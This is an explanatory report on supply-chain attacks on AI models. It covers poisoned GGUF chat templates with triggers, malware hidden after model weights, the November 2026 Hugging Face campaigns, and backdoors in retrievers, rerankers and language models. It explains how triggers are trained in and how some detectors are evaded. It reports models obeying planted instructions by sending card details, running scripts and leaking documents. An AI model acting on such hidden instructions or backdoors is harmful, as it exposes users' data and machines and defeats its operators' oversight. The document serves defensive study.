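The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model replied that he wanted Tesla to become a doctor. He wanted Tesla to enter the priesthood, but a reader who didn't know that would have no reason to doubt the model's answer.

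Within some families, larger models did worse under attack. With the trigger present, accuracy was 19.2% for the smallest Llama model and 0.2% for the largest, presumably because the larger model followed the hidden instruction more reliably. Qwen3-4B was the main exception and still answered 67.6% of questions correctly.

In the second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a certain web address in its answer. No model did so without both the trigger and the poisoned template. With both, the models included a visible link in about 90% of answers on average, a link hidden in the answer's formatting in 81%, and an encoded link in about two thirds. The last two figures may be less precise than the reported sample sizes suggest. Fogel and colleagues report 200 questions per model for hidden links and 100 for encoded ones, but all 18 hidden-link rates are multiples of 5%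 and all 18 encoded-link rates are multiples of 20%, which would be unlikely if every question were an independent test.

The inference engine, the program that loads and runs the model, made little difference. The researchers repeated the factual test with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and accuracy with the trigger fell below 10% in all 12 combinations. This is expected because all four engines run the template before the model starts.

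Results were more mixed for models that can act through tools. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the hidden instruction achieved the attacker's goal in 69% of triggered cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often ignored the instruction while reasoning about the user's task, or ran out of space before acting. The researchers attribute this to how the model reasons and don't count it as a defence.

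They also tried defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. These defences mark or filter that material, but a template adds its instruction outside it. Only one defence had a large effect. It cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B on a second set of tasks from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

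In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent test credit-card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. The purchase went through normally each time.

The dishwasher company's drafting model has no tools, so a poisoned template could only change its drafts. An employee who checks each draft might catch a strange link but would probably miss a wrong repair instruction. If the company later let the model look up orders or send email by itself, the same unchanged template could do much more harm.

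In 2024, researchers found that a malicious template could run code on the computer itself if it was loaded with llama-cpp-python, a Python library for GGUF models, because the library ran templates without restrictions. An update added restrictions, but templates can still add sentences to a prompt because they are designed to do so. A company with every update installed is therefore still exposed to malicious instructions in a template.

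Fogel and colleagues uploaded a poisoned Phi-4 model to Hugging Face, whose scanners raised no warning. Hugging Face had already told them in June 2025 that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

An integrator can compare a template line by line with the original trainer's version, and an added condition that checks the user's message for a phrase would stand out. This works well for a company with one language model, but a registry that did the same would also flag the many templates that people have adapted for honest reasons, such as adding safety rules.

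Templates can also change after download. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious web page rewrite the template of a model on the user's machine. Pinning the model to a specific registry version wouldn't have helped, because the registry's copy never changed.

### Unread space at the end of a GGUF file

GGUF files have another weakness, which an attacker can combine with a poisoned template. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains it for Malspark, a security research project. A GGUF file has five parts:

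| Part, in order | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | Format version and the number of entries that follow |
| Metadata | Architecture, tokeniser vocabulary and chat template |
| Tensor table | The shape, number type and position of each tensor |
| Padding | Filler, so that the weights start at a round position |
| Tensor data | The weights |

The tensor table determines where the model ends. If the weights start at position *D*, and tensor *i* begins *oᵢ* bytes later and is *sᵢ* bytes long, then the last byte the model needs is just before

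*D* + max(*oᵢ* + *sᵢ*).

Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the data at the positions listed in the table. An attacker can therefore append a complete Windows program after the last tensor, and the model will still load without a warning and answer as before.

The safetensors loader rejects a file with extra bytes, because the tensors described in the header must fill the rest of the file exactly. For example, a file with 12 bytes of weights would fail to load if somebody added a thirteenth byte.

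The program appended to the model file can't start by itself, so in November 2026 an attacker used the chat template to get users to extract and run it.

### The two November campaigns

On 26 November, Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The title of Malspark's report calls these downloads "victims", but Malspark acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

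An account called Mir2k published two of the models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reconstructs what happened:

| Date | What Mir2k did |
|---|---|
| 22 November | Created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon |
| 22 and 24 November | Uploaded two models with a Windows program after the last tensor and a clean chat template |
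| 26 November | Replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later |

The new templates included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of code. If a user ran that line in the Windows command window, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program was a trojan that stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and the webcam, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the trojan.

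Anyone who downloaded the models before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction that would activate it. A team that had pinned the first version would not have received that instruction later.

The second account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with access to the Windows command line to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Malspark couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown. Many customer emails would contain the trigger words. The dishwasher company's drafting service had no command-line access, so it couldn't have run the script, but the added instruction could still have spoiled the drafts.

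Antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of these files. Hugging Face's virus scan only checks files under 2 GB, so it would have skipped a large model anyway, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether the models are still available because the accounts describe different days. Malspark found all five online on 27 November. Faisal reported a day later that Hugging Face had disabled them, after 2,807 downloads. *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) also reports the block. KIberblick found all five disabled on 29 November, but a copy of a timdedid model was still available on Ollama, with 173 downloads. Its checksum matched that of the malicious file.

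### How much a count of five can show

Five in 226,310 GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000, which is a minimum because a scan finds only what its rules describe. ThreatRoundup reports that Malspark examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. An instruction to download and run a script is fairly easy to recognise in a template, but an instruction to recommend one supplier of spare parts would look much like those in legitimate templates. Fogel and colleagues also warn that an attacker who expects a scan can disguise the condition that checks for the trigger.

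Other scans produced different numbers. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, used Splunk's data analysis software on about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026. He grouped their templates, looked through roughly 50 distinct ones and found nothing malicious. His program downloaded only about the first 20 MB of each file, so it couldn't have detected a trojan at the end. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reported 24 dangerous templates, of which 20 tried to run code on the machine and four changed the model's behaviour.

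The audits looked at different sets of models on different dates and used different rules, which may explain part of the gap. *Canary* counts templates that attack vulnerable loaders, but some may have been experiments, since at least one was in a repository with "test" in its name. It reports no false positives (harmless templates flagged by mistake), but a scan can't count the attacks it missed.

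Even if Malspark missed nine out of ten malicious models, there would be about 50 of them, or one in 4,500 GGUF repositories. A repository picked at random would very probably be safe, but companies don't pick at random, and attackers choose names that people search for. All five models claimed to be "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with these labels on the site in July. Five among 6,500 would be one in 1,300, although the two figures come from different months. A business that takes its GGUF file from the original trainer avoids this group.

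The result of a scan also depends on its date. On 25 November, both Mir2k models still had clean templates, and only a check of the bytes after the last tensor would have exposed them. Malspark's scanning tool, gguf-radar, checks both those bytes and the template. Neither check would find a HiddenLayer-style change to a vocabulary entry, so the count of five does not measure how many altered tokenisers are on the site.

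## Hidden behaviour in embedding models, rerankers and language models

A model can misbehave even if its files pass every check described so far. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safetensors and the registries' scanners deal only with code that runs while a model loads, whereas behaviour trained into the weights appears when the model is in use.

Most of the research concerns backdoors, which cause bad behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a rare string, an everyday word, one particular question or a date. A poisoned chat template works similarly, except that a reviewer can read the trigger condition in the template, which isn't possible when the backdoor is in the model's weights.

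### How an embedding model ranks passages

If *f* is the embedding model, the score of a passage *d* for a query *q* is the cosine between their vectors:

*s*(*q*, *d*) = cos(*f*(*q*), *f*(*d*))

Top-*k* retrieval returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, and the dishwasher company uses *k* = 50. The model's weights determine both vectors, so whoever trained the model has a great deal of control over which past cases the search returns.

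A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how a backdoor can exploit this. The vectors all have a length of almost exactly 1, so the cosine of any two is approximately the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For an ordinary query and the right passage, that is 1 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.44 = 0.90.

| Query | Query vector | Score of the right passage (0.90, 0.44) | Score of the attacker's passage (0.20, 0.98) |
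|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| With the trigger | (0.20, 0.98) | about 0.61 | about 1.00 |

The trigger moves the query to the attacker's passage, which now ranks first. The passage vectors haven't changed, so an engineer inspecting the index would find nothing odd. In an archive of 200,000 cases, thousands of other passages could also score above 0.61, which would push the right one out of the top 50.

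### Training a backdoor into a retriever

The component that fetches passages is called the retriever, and here it is the embedding model plus the database search. Developers usually train an embedding model on pairs of a query *x* and a passage *d⁺* that answers it, along with other passages that don't. A common loss, which training tries to make small, is

ℓ(*x*, *d⁺*) = −log [ exp(*s*(*x*, *d⁺*)/*c*) / Σ exp(*s*(*x*, *d*)/*c*) ]

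The sum runs over all the passages in the comparison, and *c* is a small constant that magnifies differences between scores. The loss is near zero when the right passage scores well above the rest.

An attacker can use the same formula twice. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, write the combined goal as

*L* = *L*(clean) + λ · *L*(attack)

The clean term pairs ordinary queries with the right passages. The attack term pairs queries that contain the trigger with the passage the attacker wants, and λ sets the attack term's weight.

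With the illustrative vectors and *c* = 0.1, the attack term for a triggered query falls from about 7.0 to about 0.02 when the query's vector moves from (1, 0) to (0.20, 0.98). Training therefore pushes triggered queries towards the attacker's passage. The same move would raise an ordinary query's clean term from about 0.001 to about 3.9, so training keeps ordinary queries where they are.

Benchmark scores look normal for the same reason. Benchmarks measure performance on ordinary queries, which the clean term preserves. Even if one benchmark question in 1,000 contains the trigger, getting it completely wrong lowers the average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

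### Planting documents in the archive

An attacker who doesn't control the model can also change search results by adding text to the collection being searched. The dishwasher company's archive contains old customer emails, so in principle an attacker only has to email the company and wait for staff to close the case. Planted passages typically repeat the question they are meant to answer, which makes them rank highly. Pinning, signing or replacing the embedding model doesn't remove them from the collection.

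The two attacks are easy to confuse because many retriever backdoors combine them. The attacker must publish a model that favours certain passages and get those passages into the victim's archive. If a study reports a 90% success rate for such an attack, that is the rate once the attacker has done both.

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used rare strings such as "cf" and everyday phrases such as "Can you tell me?" as triggers. The researchers used a language model to write passages supporting the attacker's false answers, added these to the collection, and trained the retriever to return them for triggered questions. On a standard set of factual questions, four language models then gave exactly the attacker's answer 76.5% to 90% of the time. For three of the four, the figure with a clean system was 5% or less.

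Ordinary users can trigger a backdoor by accident. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) used grammar errors as the trigger. The retriever often returned planted passages for questions with grammar errors, even though these passages made up only 0.048% of the collection, but it returned almost none for error-free questions. Customers who write in a hurry would often set off such a backdoor, while a team testing with carefully written questions might never detect it.

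### DisarmRAG and edits to specific questions

Language models have become better at ignoring planted text. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026, an extended version of a 2025 paper) found that planted documents produced the attacker's answer 82.3% of the time on average. This fell to 22.3% when the system's standing instructions told the language model to check what it was given.

Their attack gets around the check by making the retriever return one more passage, an instruction to trust the other passages. The instruction has nothing to do with the customer's question, so an ordinary retriever wouldn't return it. Dai and colleagues edited the retriever's weights so that it returns the instruction, but only for one chosen question. One part of the loss moves the vectors of the question and the instruction closer together. Another part keeps the vectors of the question and its close neighbours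 near their original positions, so the instruction's vector moves the most, unlike in the two-dimensional example.

The tests used 100 questions from each of three collections. With the retriever Contriever and the language model GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded on 94% of questions from one collection, compared with 48% for the best attack that only planted documents. Success ranged from 65% to 95% across two versions of Contriever, six language models and all three collections, so the "exceeding 90%" in the paper's summary applies to the better cases.

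The edit was hard to see in benchmark scores. With a single target question, no measure on the three main collections fell by more than about 1.1 percentage points. With 25 target questions in one model, some measures fell by up to about 5 points. In GTE, another family of embedding models, a single target question lowered scores by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

In a similar experiment, described in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited the embedding model the dishwasher company uses, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and another popular model, BGE-M3. The edits promoted chosen passages, either planted or already in the collection, for 100 questions at a time. The average number of promoted passages in the top five results rose from 2.65 to 4.93 on one collection, from 1.87 to 4.84 on a second and from 4.72 to 5.00 on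 a third. On the third collection, the passages filled nearly all five places before the edit, so there was little room for an increase.

These edits depend on the attacker guessing what people will ask. Ms Okafor's email is harder to guess than a short factual question that many people phrase the same way, because the email has its own wording, order number and address.

### Backdoor in the Loop

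A backdoored retriever can do more damage when an agent does the searching. An agent is a language model that chooses its own steps, so it may search several times. The passages retrieved in one round influence its next query and whether it stops searching.

In September 2026, Xu and colleagues tested a supply-chain version of this. The victim downloads a backdoored retriever from a public registry and uses it to search an unaltered collection. The attacker does not control the agent. In the system they tested, each search combines the user's original question with the agent's latest query, so a trigger in the question stays in every round.

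The researchers trained backdoors into two retrievers, E5 and Contriever. For the main attack they used 27,500 ordinary examples and 2,752 poisoned ones that used the trigger "author", "how" or "##". They then asked 1,000 questions from each of two sets and scored the answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well an answer's words match the correct answer.

| Aim of the backdoor | Questions with the trigger | Questions without it |
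|---|---|---|
| Keep useful passages out of the results | F1 falls by 18.8 to 30.9 points | F1 changes by at most 1.92 points |
| Keep returning one chosen document | It appears in every round for at least 99.8% of questions | It appears at all for 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Prolong the search (strongest version) | 78% to 88% more rounds, 80% to 126% longer waits, and F1 falls by 24 to 29 points | Little change |

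For the second aim, the researchers picked an existing document about Pavia Cathedral, and it ranked first in more than 99.7% of the search rounds. The agents ran about one more search round than usual, but this didn't correct their answers. Achieving the third aim costs the victim money because each extra round gives the language model more text to process.

Ordinary users can set off such a backdoor by accident. On 90 unmodified questions containing the word "author", F1 fell by 13.9 to 34.7 points. Accidental triggering makes the attack more harmful but also easier to find. The reassuring figures in the last column come from questions without the trigger. A company whose test set includes many questions containing "how" should notice the errors on them, so a rare string is a much safer trigger for the attacker.

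The attacks also rely on the attacker knowing the victim's collection. That is plausible for published scientific papers or technical manuals, but the dishwasher company's case archive is private. An attacker could still train on invented customer emails, but the experiments don't show how well a backdoor would work on an archive the attacker has never seen.

### Rerankers

There is less evidence on backdoors in rerankers, but it suggests that they are just as vulnerable. *BadJudge* (2025) trained a BERT-based reranker on 200,000 passages, 10% of which contained the string "cf". The reranker then put the poisoned passage first for more than 96% of 6,980 queries. The trigger here is in the passage, so the attack works only if the attacker can get a marked text into the archive and the first search retrieves it.

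In a smaller check, Dai and colleagues edited a reranker's weights for individual questions. Over 50 questions, the average score of the attacker's passage rose from 0.000 to 0.999, while other scores changed by less than 0.005 on average. They didn't test this in a complete system. Neither experiment measured the success rate of attacks on a current reranker in a full customer-service pipeline.

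A clean reranker examines the query and each passage together, so it can correct some of a bad retriever's rankings, but only among the passages the retriever sends. The dishwasher company's reranker receives 50 hits. If a backdoor pushes the right case from first place to twentieth, the reranker can move it back up, but if the case drops to place 300, the reranker never receives it.

Most of the evidence comes from tests that plant documents and use clean retrievers. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned rerankers on harmless documents only and added the question to every candidate passage, so that a planted passage gained nothing by repeating it. With one of the rerankers, the success rate of an older attack fell from 85.8% to 3.0%, but that of plain disinformation fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%. They then wrote passages in a more authoritative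 style with very small spelling changes, and report that this attack worked well even with a single planted document.

Reranking was less effective against attacks in other tests. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a clean reranker reduced the share of attacks that reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and a larger one reduced it to 68.4%. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) worked subtle instructions into otherwise relevant text, which stayed in the top five about 85% to 91% of the time, including with a Qwen reranker.

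A clean reranker therefore offers some protection against unwanted passages but can't recover missing ones. Combining embedding search with keyword search doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. When Dai and colleagues gave keyword matches 30% of the weight in the score, their attack still succeeded on 90% of questions, because the edited embedding model scored the attacker's instruction so highly.

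### Identifying the embedding model from outside

*The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) shows that an outsider can often work out which embedding model a company uses by asking questions, even if the company keeps the model's name secret. The name is useful to attackers who plant documents, because they often tailor the documents to a particular model.

Embedding models trained for the same task can still retrieve different passages for the same query, and researchers have used these differences to identify which model a system uses. Where the system shows the passages it found, they ran the same queries through the system and candidate models and looked for the model that returned the same passages. Where the system shows only a written answer, they wrote queries that would bring up a chosen topic with one model but not with others.

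The evaluation covered 53 retrievers, and the simulated attacker had access to only 19 of them. For the other 34, the correct answer was that the model was unknown.

| What the outsider sees | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| The full ranking of passages | 100% |
| The top three passages, in no particular order | 94.3% |
| Only the language model's answer | 92.5% |

The method also has legitimate uses, such as checking that a provider runs the model it advertises. The dishwasher company is a harder target than these systems, or than a public chatbot that answers instantly, because each probe is an email and an employee reads and edits every reply.

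### Language models that leak retrieved documents

A backdoor in the language model can reveal the retrieved passages. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data of three small language models. Each example contained some documents, a question and a trigger word, and the desired output was a copy of the documents. The retriever and the document collection were clean.

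With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoored Gemma-2B-IT model reproduced at least one of the top three documents for an average of 94.1% of triggered questions across four medical question sets. The average was 96.7% for a Qwen model and 81.6% for a Llama model. On one set, the Llama model answered 54.4% of ordinary questions correctly with the backdoor and 52.8% without it, so a test of its medical knowledge would not have raised suspicion.

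The backdoor also made Gemma-2B-IT more vulnerable to attackers who didn't know the trigger. On one medical test, three known prompt injections that told the model to repeat its documents worked at most 1% of the time on the original model and 16% to 19% of the time on the backdoored one. When the model was fine-tuned on clean data instead, they worked at most 0.6% of the time, so the poisoned examples caused the increase. The researchers suspect that these examples strengthened a general tendency to copy from the documents.

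Telling the model not to repeat its documents only reduced successful copying from 97.0% to 94.6%. A filter that compared the output with the documents stopped verbatim copying completely, but it was less effective against a version trained to paraphrase the documents, whose success rate fell from 65.4% to 43.0%.

At the dishwasher company, an email containing the trigger would produce a draft reply with five other customers' cases pasted in. An employee would almost certainly notice them, but could miss a paraphrase on a busy day. If the company sent replies automatically, the attacker would receive the other customers' details.

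Later research has examined models that can act through tools. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and one additional tool call that sent out credentials. The fine-tuned agent made this call only when the date was in 2026. A date is a convenient trigger because the attacker doesn't have to send anything, and a team that tested the agent in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong.

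An attacker can also plant a backdoor without a poisoned dataset, by editing a model's weights directly. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters. The edit took under six minutes and made the model write a short marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary test prompts, the edited model's first choice of next token matched the original's at every position checked. Eight prompts are very few, however, and a similar measurement on the much smaller GPT-2 showed a large change in behaviour. In separate experiments, modified models wrote text in the form of a tool call. Tanveer stresses that this text is only a request, and that whether anything happens depends on the permissions in the surrounding software.

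### Backdoors from honest publishers

The publisher of a model may not know that the model is backdoored. Publishers often fine-tune on public datasets and text collected from the web, and Peng and colleagues assume an attacker who can add examples to the dataset but does not control the training. If an honest publisher trains on that dataset, it releases a backdoored model with a genuine signature from a reputable account.

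An attacker may need few poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) trained agents on recordings of agents at work. With 40 poisoned recordings the backdoor never worked, and with 80 it worked about 1% of the time. With 100, or 2.5% of the data, it worked 97% of the time. A publisher would have to find those 100 among roughly 4,000 recordings. The study also considers an attacker who tampers with the environment in which the publisher records the agents, without touching the dataset itself.

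Publishers who adapt an existing model can also pass on a backdoor in its weights. Dai and colleagues count more than 355 fine-tuned versions of BGE-M3, including versions for Korean and for legal texts. Developers often improve a retriever by training it on passages that look relevant but are wrong, and *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* found that this made it more susceptible to the backdoor.

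### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning a suspicious model on the integrator's own data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce errors on the training examples, and if none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors to correct.

Xu and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from their E5 retriever by training it further on 27,500 clean examples, with 5 to 30 passes through the data. They also tried setting 30% of the weights to zero before this training. In the reported results, triggered questions still scored 28.6 to 30.1 points lower than clean ones on one question set and 23.1 to 24.1 points lower on the other. A more elaborate method, in which the defender adds a second backdoor and then trains it away, completely removed the second backdoor but left the first in place.

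Hidden behaviour is also hard to remove from language models. SilentCall's review of earlier work describes models from 2024 whose harmful behaviour, triggered by cues such as the stated year, persisted through safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove such behaviour. However, it cites a specialised technique, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved removal in the models tested and didn't require knowledge of the trigger.

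An integrator can't easily tell whether an attempt to remove hidden behaviour has worked, because confirming it requires knowing the trigger. Starting again from weights with a better-known history is usually simpler.

### Detecting backdoors in open weights

Since late 2025, researchers have published several detectors for hidden behaviour in language models. Some run the suspect model and study its output, while others examine only its weights.

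Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announces a scanner for backdoors in language models. A model often memorises parts of its training data, including the poisoned examples, so the scanner has the model generate text without a prompt and searches that text for possible triggers.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method for checking a model's responses while the model is in use. The method measures how far the meaning of the responses departs from normal and checks the model's answers to fixed control questions against a known baseline.

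Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model:

1. Subtract the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it.
3. Take the same measurement on about five clean fine-tuned versions of the base model, and calculate how many standard deviations the suspect's value lies above their average.
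4. Report the token with the highest result, leaving out punctuation and short fragments.

Without the third step, the method finds nothing, because all fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

Tanveer combines weight comparisons with a search for triggers and an inspection of the model's output. The published results look like this:

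| Detector | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean models | Scope of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Backdoors with a fixed output, in models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Semantic drift | 92.5% accuracy overall | None | A small test on one backdoored model |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, or 2 of 6 without a correction for training settings | Ordinary backdoors in two small models |
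| Tanveer | 4 of 5 | All 17 rated "suspicious", none "backdoored" | The set of models used to develop the scanner |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner, which come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, are the most useful because they cover the most models. The scanner missed about one backdoor in eight. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of around 20%. For models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six cases.

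The method depends on the trigger appearing in text the model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. Triggers that are fixed strings are much easier to find than those based on a topic or tone.

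Tanveer's scanner cleared none of the models. It rated the fifth backdoored model "suspicious", the same rating it gave all 17 clean ones, so a company that rejected every suspicious model would have none left to use. Semantic drift produced no false alarms, so its only errors were backdoored responses it missed.

Khilar's method has a perfect score on ordinary backdoors, but Khilar also showed how an attacker could defeat it. When training penalised the measurement the detector uses, the method recovered no triggers, while the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy was unchanged. Reading weights may also not work on large models. Khilar cites a comparison in which the score of other weight-based detectors fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.50.

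These four detectors are for language models. For retrievers, Xu and colleagues tested how well seven older methods could tell triggered questions from clean ones. The best scored 96.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The researchers then had the attacker add a second, decoy backdoor and partly train it away, which lowered this method's score to 79.3 and left the real backdoor working. The final comparison included only 30 questions that naturally contained the trigger, so the exact figures are uncertain. A company that doesn't know the trigger would also struggle to assemble such a test.

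Khilar reviews cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection. These proofs don't necessarily cover backdoors that arise from poisoned training data. One researcher Khilar cites argues that someone with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that ordinary training can learn from examples. If so, a backdoor that an honest publisher introduced by training on bad data would be easier to find than one that a skilled attacker wrote into the weights by hand.

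### No reported cases in production

In these studies, the researchers backdoored the models themselves. None reports a backdoor in the weights of a model that a company was using in production. Xu and colleagues state that they worked with public test data in closed environments, as do Dai and colleagues. The closest to a real case is a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security put a language model with altered weights on Hugging Face to show that such a model could spread false information. According to Dai and colleagues, the altered model's benchmark accuracy differed from the original's by less than 0.1%.

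The lack of reported cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare. Researchers and security companies look hard for malicious models, and the campaigns they have found used Python files, scripts, pickle files and chat templates. An attacker who wants passwords or cryptocurrency can get them faster with code than with a subtly trained embedding model.

It is weak evidence, however, because a backdoor in the weights would be hard to notice. A stolen password or a mining program leaves traces that an administrator can follow. If the dishwasher company's search returned the wrong case for one email in a thousand, staff would blame an imperfect model, and they would usually be right. Nor has anyone searched for backdoors in weights on the scale of Malspark's scan, which checked every public repository on Hugging Face for poisoned templates. With current detectors, a scan of millions of models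 would miss some backdoors and could produce a very large number of false alarms.

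## How developers handle flagged models in practice

A scanner's warning about a model helps only if it reaches the people whose programs use it. Protect AI publishes its findings on Hugging Face models in a searchable database, which listed problems with 16,977 models in January 2026. Nguyen and colleagues took the names of all these models and looked for software that uses them.

### Where the flagged models turned up

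The researchers searched public code on GitHub for each flagged model's exact name and recorded any software packages that the matching repositories published. They then used Hugging Face's data to find models that people had fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and web applications that refer to them.

| Place | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 code repositories |
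| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 code repositories |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models, of which 43 are also flagged |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Most of the packages are container images, which companies often use to run software in production. But the researchers counted a package if its code repository mentioned a flagged model, so some of these images may include only the model's name, not its weights.

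A few models account for much of the third row. Ultralytics/YOLO11 has 100 descendants, and the next three have 50, 32 and 24. But of the 3,765 flagged models that name a base model, only 57 have a base that is also flagged. In most cases, the person who adapted the model probably added the file that caused the warning, unless nobody had scanned the base.

### One sentiment classifier in four places

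Apart from a model meant for software tests, the flagged model with the most references is the sentiment classifier lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student (distilbert-student for short). It rates text in several languages as positive, neutral or negative. The dishwasher company could use it to move its angriest customers to the front of the queue.

Protect AI gave the model the code PAIT-PYTCH-100, which means that a PyTorch file can run arbitrary code when it loads, according to Palo Alto Networks' entry for another model with the same code, *jameslahm / yoloe*.

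Distilbert-student's name appears 594 times in public code. Of the repositories that contain it, five publish container images and two belong to well-known, maintained projects. One of those two projects is Activepieces, a platform for automating office work. Its Hugging Face plug-in includes the model's name, and the project publishes container images built from that code. However, the plug-in is written in TypeScript and PyTorch's pickle loader runs in Python, so the plug-in may send text to a hosted copy of the model and never load the weights itself.

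The other is Spark NLP, a text-analysis library. Its catalogue also has a ready-to-use model with almost the same name as distilbert-student and describes it as adapted from Hugging Face for production use. Spark NLP's *distilbert_base_multilingual_cased_sentiments_student_pr_1_pipeline* (2025) credits an account called Lyubka and doesn't mention lxyuan. The name suggests that Lyubka's model is a copy, which a search for flagged names could miss.

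Some applications on Hugging Face load distilbert-student directly. Only four of its fine-tuned descendants have moved to safetensors. Most of the descendants had no scan result, although several showed warnings about their pickle files. A copy of the model's page from December 2024 listed 52 applications and 15 descendants, and Nguyen and colleagues later found 82 and 24. Protect AI's entry also dates from 2024, so people probably kept adopting the model after the warning.

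It's less clear that they were in danger. Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student* has a safetensors label, and its training log from May 2023 shows that the weights were saved to a pickle file, so the repository appears to offer both formats. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers loads the safetensors weights if there are any. A developer who copies the one-line example from the model card and has a recent version of the library would probably never load the pickle file. An older version might load it, and a program that specifies the pickle file by name would.

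### What a flag means

Protect AI labels a pickle file PAIT-PKL-101 if it contains suspicious code that the company hasn't conclusively found to be malicious, and PAIT-PKL-100 if the company has conclusively found the code to be malicious. The label for distilbert-student also ends in 100, so the scanner presumably put it in the more serious group. But even a serious label can be wrong, as Qin and colleagues found when they inspected "unsafe" pickle files by hand.

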